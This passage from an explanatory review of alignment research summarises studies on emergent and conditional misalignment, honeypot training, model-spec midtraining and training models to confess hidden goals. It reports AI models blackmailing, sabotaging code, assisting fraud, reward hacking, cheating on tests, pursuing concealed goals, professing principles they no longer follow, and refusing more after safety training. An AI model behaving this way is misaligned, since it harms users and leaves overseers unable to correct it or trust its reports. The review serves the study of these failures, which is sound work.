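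Sonnet 4.5 and the later models differ in many other ways, so honeypot training may not explain the whole difference between them. A better comparison uses experimental versions of a single model, Sonnet 4. Kutasov and colleagues tested them with an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. The version trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better overall than the versions trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of honeypots.

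Even a broad assessment can miss problems. A year after the blackmail report, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Corrections that hold only in some contexts

Bad behaviour can spread from narrow training much more easily than good behaviour did in the first honeypot experiment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models to write insecure code caused harmful behaviour unrelated to coding, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of general questions.

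Misconduct learned through harmful fine-tuning spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Where the misconduct spreads therefore depends partly on how the model already processes different questions, not only on the bad examples.

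Whether misconduct spreads also depends on the apparent reason for the action. In the original 2025 experiments, reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, it did not spread when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same code, but it was helping a teacher instead of putting an unsuspecting user at risk.

That protection was incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models that had seemed safe, adding cues that resembled the models' training data. One cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code, and another was a note that the user was preparing materials for a class. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions.

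| Training | Model | Without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The third row is the closest to correcting a model after a failure, and its result is fairly encouraging. The cue raised the rate of misaligned answers tenfold, but only to about one in 250. Mixing good conversations with the bad code was much less effective because it hid the misconduct from the ordinary test without removing it.

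Correction has worked less well in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) and had also become misaligned in other ways. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misconduct in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

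This is a bigger change of context than adding a cue to a chat question, which may explain why so much more of the misconduct persisted. It also resembles the gap Kutasov and colleagues found in the Claude 4 models, whose safety training had covered conversation but not action.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad examples teach a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency to misbehave when certain features of the training text are present. The corrections they tested mostly remove the general tendency. When those features reappear, the model still gives harmful answers on many subjects, not just coding, so the correction behaves like a patch.

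To find the misconduct that remains, a developer needs to know which cues to try, which is difficult when nobody knows which training examples were bad. In one experiment, researchers trained models with an instruction that made an unwanted persona seem acceptable, so that the persona would not appear without that instruction. Other instructions could still bring the persona back, including one with the opposite meaning.

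Another option is to make safety training more varied. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to conversations in which users made harmful requests. The tools didn't help with the requests, and the users' messages stayed the same, but reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these conversations improved the model's honeypot scores faster. The effect was small but statistically significant.

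### Reasons, variety or quality?

Kutasov and colleagues believe their best training worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. This would fit the finding that people learn more from errors that come with an explanation. But the successful responses may also have been better in other ways, and the advice covered situations quite unlike the honeypots.

Variety can't explain the fall from 15% to 3%, because both sets of responses came from the same kind of scenario. It also can't explain the effect of the final rewriting step, which changed the responses but not the users' questions. The number of examples doesn't explain the fall either, because the results were similar when the researchers limited every set to 8,000 examples.

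Reasons are harder to separate from quality, because a rewritten response may contain both better explanations and better advice. A clean test would keep the model's decisions and response length the same and change only the reasons, for example by replacing them with irrelevant ones.

The responses in the first honeypot set may also have been too familiar to Sonnet 4. The model already behaved well in 78% of the tests, so the researchers were mostly training it on text it was already likely to write. The loss formula implies that such text changes a model's weights less than surprising text does. Responses written with extra instructions, or rewritten to fit the constitution, would have been less familiar and could have had a larger effect whether or not they contained good reasons.

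#### The case for reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of reasons more directly. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave and why. In a simple demonstration, they then fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The documents for one copy had attributed these preferences to valuing affordable things, and the documents for the other to valuing American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy also preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

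Both copies trained on the same cheese examples, so the difference must come from the documents. The examples fitted either general rule, and the reason stated in the documents determined which one the model learned.

They then used the method against misconduct in tests like Anthropic's. The documents explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and the fine-tuning used ordinary conversations in which the model behaved well. Together, the documents and conversations reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither was as effective alone. Without the documents, training on conversations that included the model's step-by-step reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

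In another experiment, the researchers added either an explanation of the values behind each rule or an equal length of more specific rules to the same five rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations worked better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more specific rules.

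This is good evidence that reasons add something beyond detail, though detail also helped. The experiments used open models from other companies, but three of the five researchers also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so the support is not fully independent.

#### Good behaviour without the documents

Reinforcement learning can also make good behaviour spread, without documents explaining the reasons for it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations about health that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution about risks. A comparison model received the same amount of ordinary training instead.

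The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 percentage points on average. One test gave it coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, and its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. This is far transfer, the fourth rung of the ladder, and it means training can affect behaviour in many subjects without covering them all.

To find out what caused such gains, the researchers took another version of the data, which covered many subjects, and rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. With the same conversations, the model improved significantly on seven of ten tests under the original rewards and on none under the helpfulness rewards. The gains therefore depended on the standard for judging the responses, not just on the variety of the conversations.

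That result favours quality as the explanation, if quality means meeting specific standards rather than being generally helpful. Reasons could still matter, because a response that meets those standards will often include them.

Part of the improvement may come from refusing more often. In the alignment tests, the model trained on many subjects refused 23.9% of requests and the comparison model refused 13.2%. For everyday requests, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. But the model trained on many subjects still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused.

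The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. Tests built from real users' conversations are harder to recognise. The model improved on 14 of the 16 tests of this kind, but its average gain on them was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points across all 53 tests. So some of the improvement probably carries over to ordinary use, but the gain there may be smaller than the overall average.

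#### When the reasons don't hold

Training on documents about good behaviour doesn't always help. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. (The 65% is higher than the earlier 22% because it covers only blackmail.) But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports little benefit from a similar approach. One model was trained on about 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the right action, and another on as many in which AIs chose the wrong one. Both then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

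The first model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions that were similar to the documents. The two models behaved similarly in most tests that used more realistic conversations, though the first was less likely to use blackmail. When they acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model that had read neither set of documents.

OpenAI's documents described individual choices, including why the AI rejected the alternative, rather than a constitution for the model itself. The later training also included no safety examples. That may explain much of the disagreement with Anthropic, because Li, Wichers and colleagues also found that documents did little without accompanying examples of good behaviour.

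Even when documents steer a model, a few contrary examples can undo the effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a job in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow a fair-allocation charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

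The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that broke the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. This result makes sense because "choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 examples, while "follow the charter" fits only 8,028. The two rules gave different answers only in the 164 new examples, and in all of those the assignment went to the cheapest crew.

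The model still described and endorsed the charter as readily as before, which is worrying for a developer because asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change.

Rules without examples also carried over only partly. In another experiment, the training assignments illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time if it had read the documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Most of these results come from single training runs in one artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues note that leading developers may have better methods.

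The evidence is strongest for the quality of the responses, because changing the responses or the standard for judging them made a large difference while the situations stayed the same. Reasons matter most when the examples fit more than one rule, as the cheese experiment shows, but they do little to counteract examples that contradict them. Variety helps a correction carry over to new contexts, though there is little evidence that it does much on its own.

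### Learning to admit an error

None of these corrections had a model learn from its own wrong answers. Li, Phuong and Tan came closer in *Spilling the Beans* (2025), where they trained GPT-4.1 to make factual errors and then admit them. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, which made 770 examples. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

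They then gave the model long tasks in which it helped a user while pursuing a second goal. The model's instructions stated this goal and told it to keep the goal secret. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a secret goal.

They measured the results with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are true) and recall (the share of hidden goals that the model admits):

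F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The trained model's F1 score for admitting hidden goals averaged 0.98. F1 combines precision and recall, which would both be 0.98 if a model admitted 98 of 100 hidden goals and made two false admissions. The original model always denied having a hidden goal and scored 0. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its goals, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

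The model learned to be honest about its conduct when asked, and this honesty carried over from school questions to hidden goals in tasks of up to 150 steps, which is far transfer. But the model still pursued its hidden goals about as successfully as before, and was no easier for a monitoring program to catch.

The wrong answers seem to have been essential. When the researchers supplied them as context and trained the model only on the admissions, it admitted far fewer hidden goals in two of the four tasks and revealed no details in any. Telling the model to produce the wrong answers itself partly restored the effect. In critique training, by contrast, a model's own errors had no advantage over errors made by others.

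In another experiment, the researchers chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. Calling that answer false was correct but contradicted what the model appeared to believe, and training the model to do so removed most of the effect. Training it to call the answer true brought much of the effect back. The model had therefore learned to report what it believed, which is different from learning to recognise its errors.

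The model may have confessed more often partly because it had become less obedient, since its instructions told it to hide its goals. After training, it followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers traced this drop to the training on wrong answers, which the confessions also depended on. They think disobedience contributed but was probably not the main cause, which seems reasonable because the confession rate changed much more than obedience did.

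The experiment also made honesty easier than it might be in practice. The errors came from a script, and the model's instructions stated its hidden goals. A model that acquired a goal during training might be unable to describe it, even if it answered honestly.
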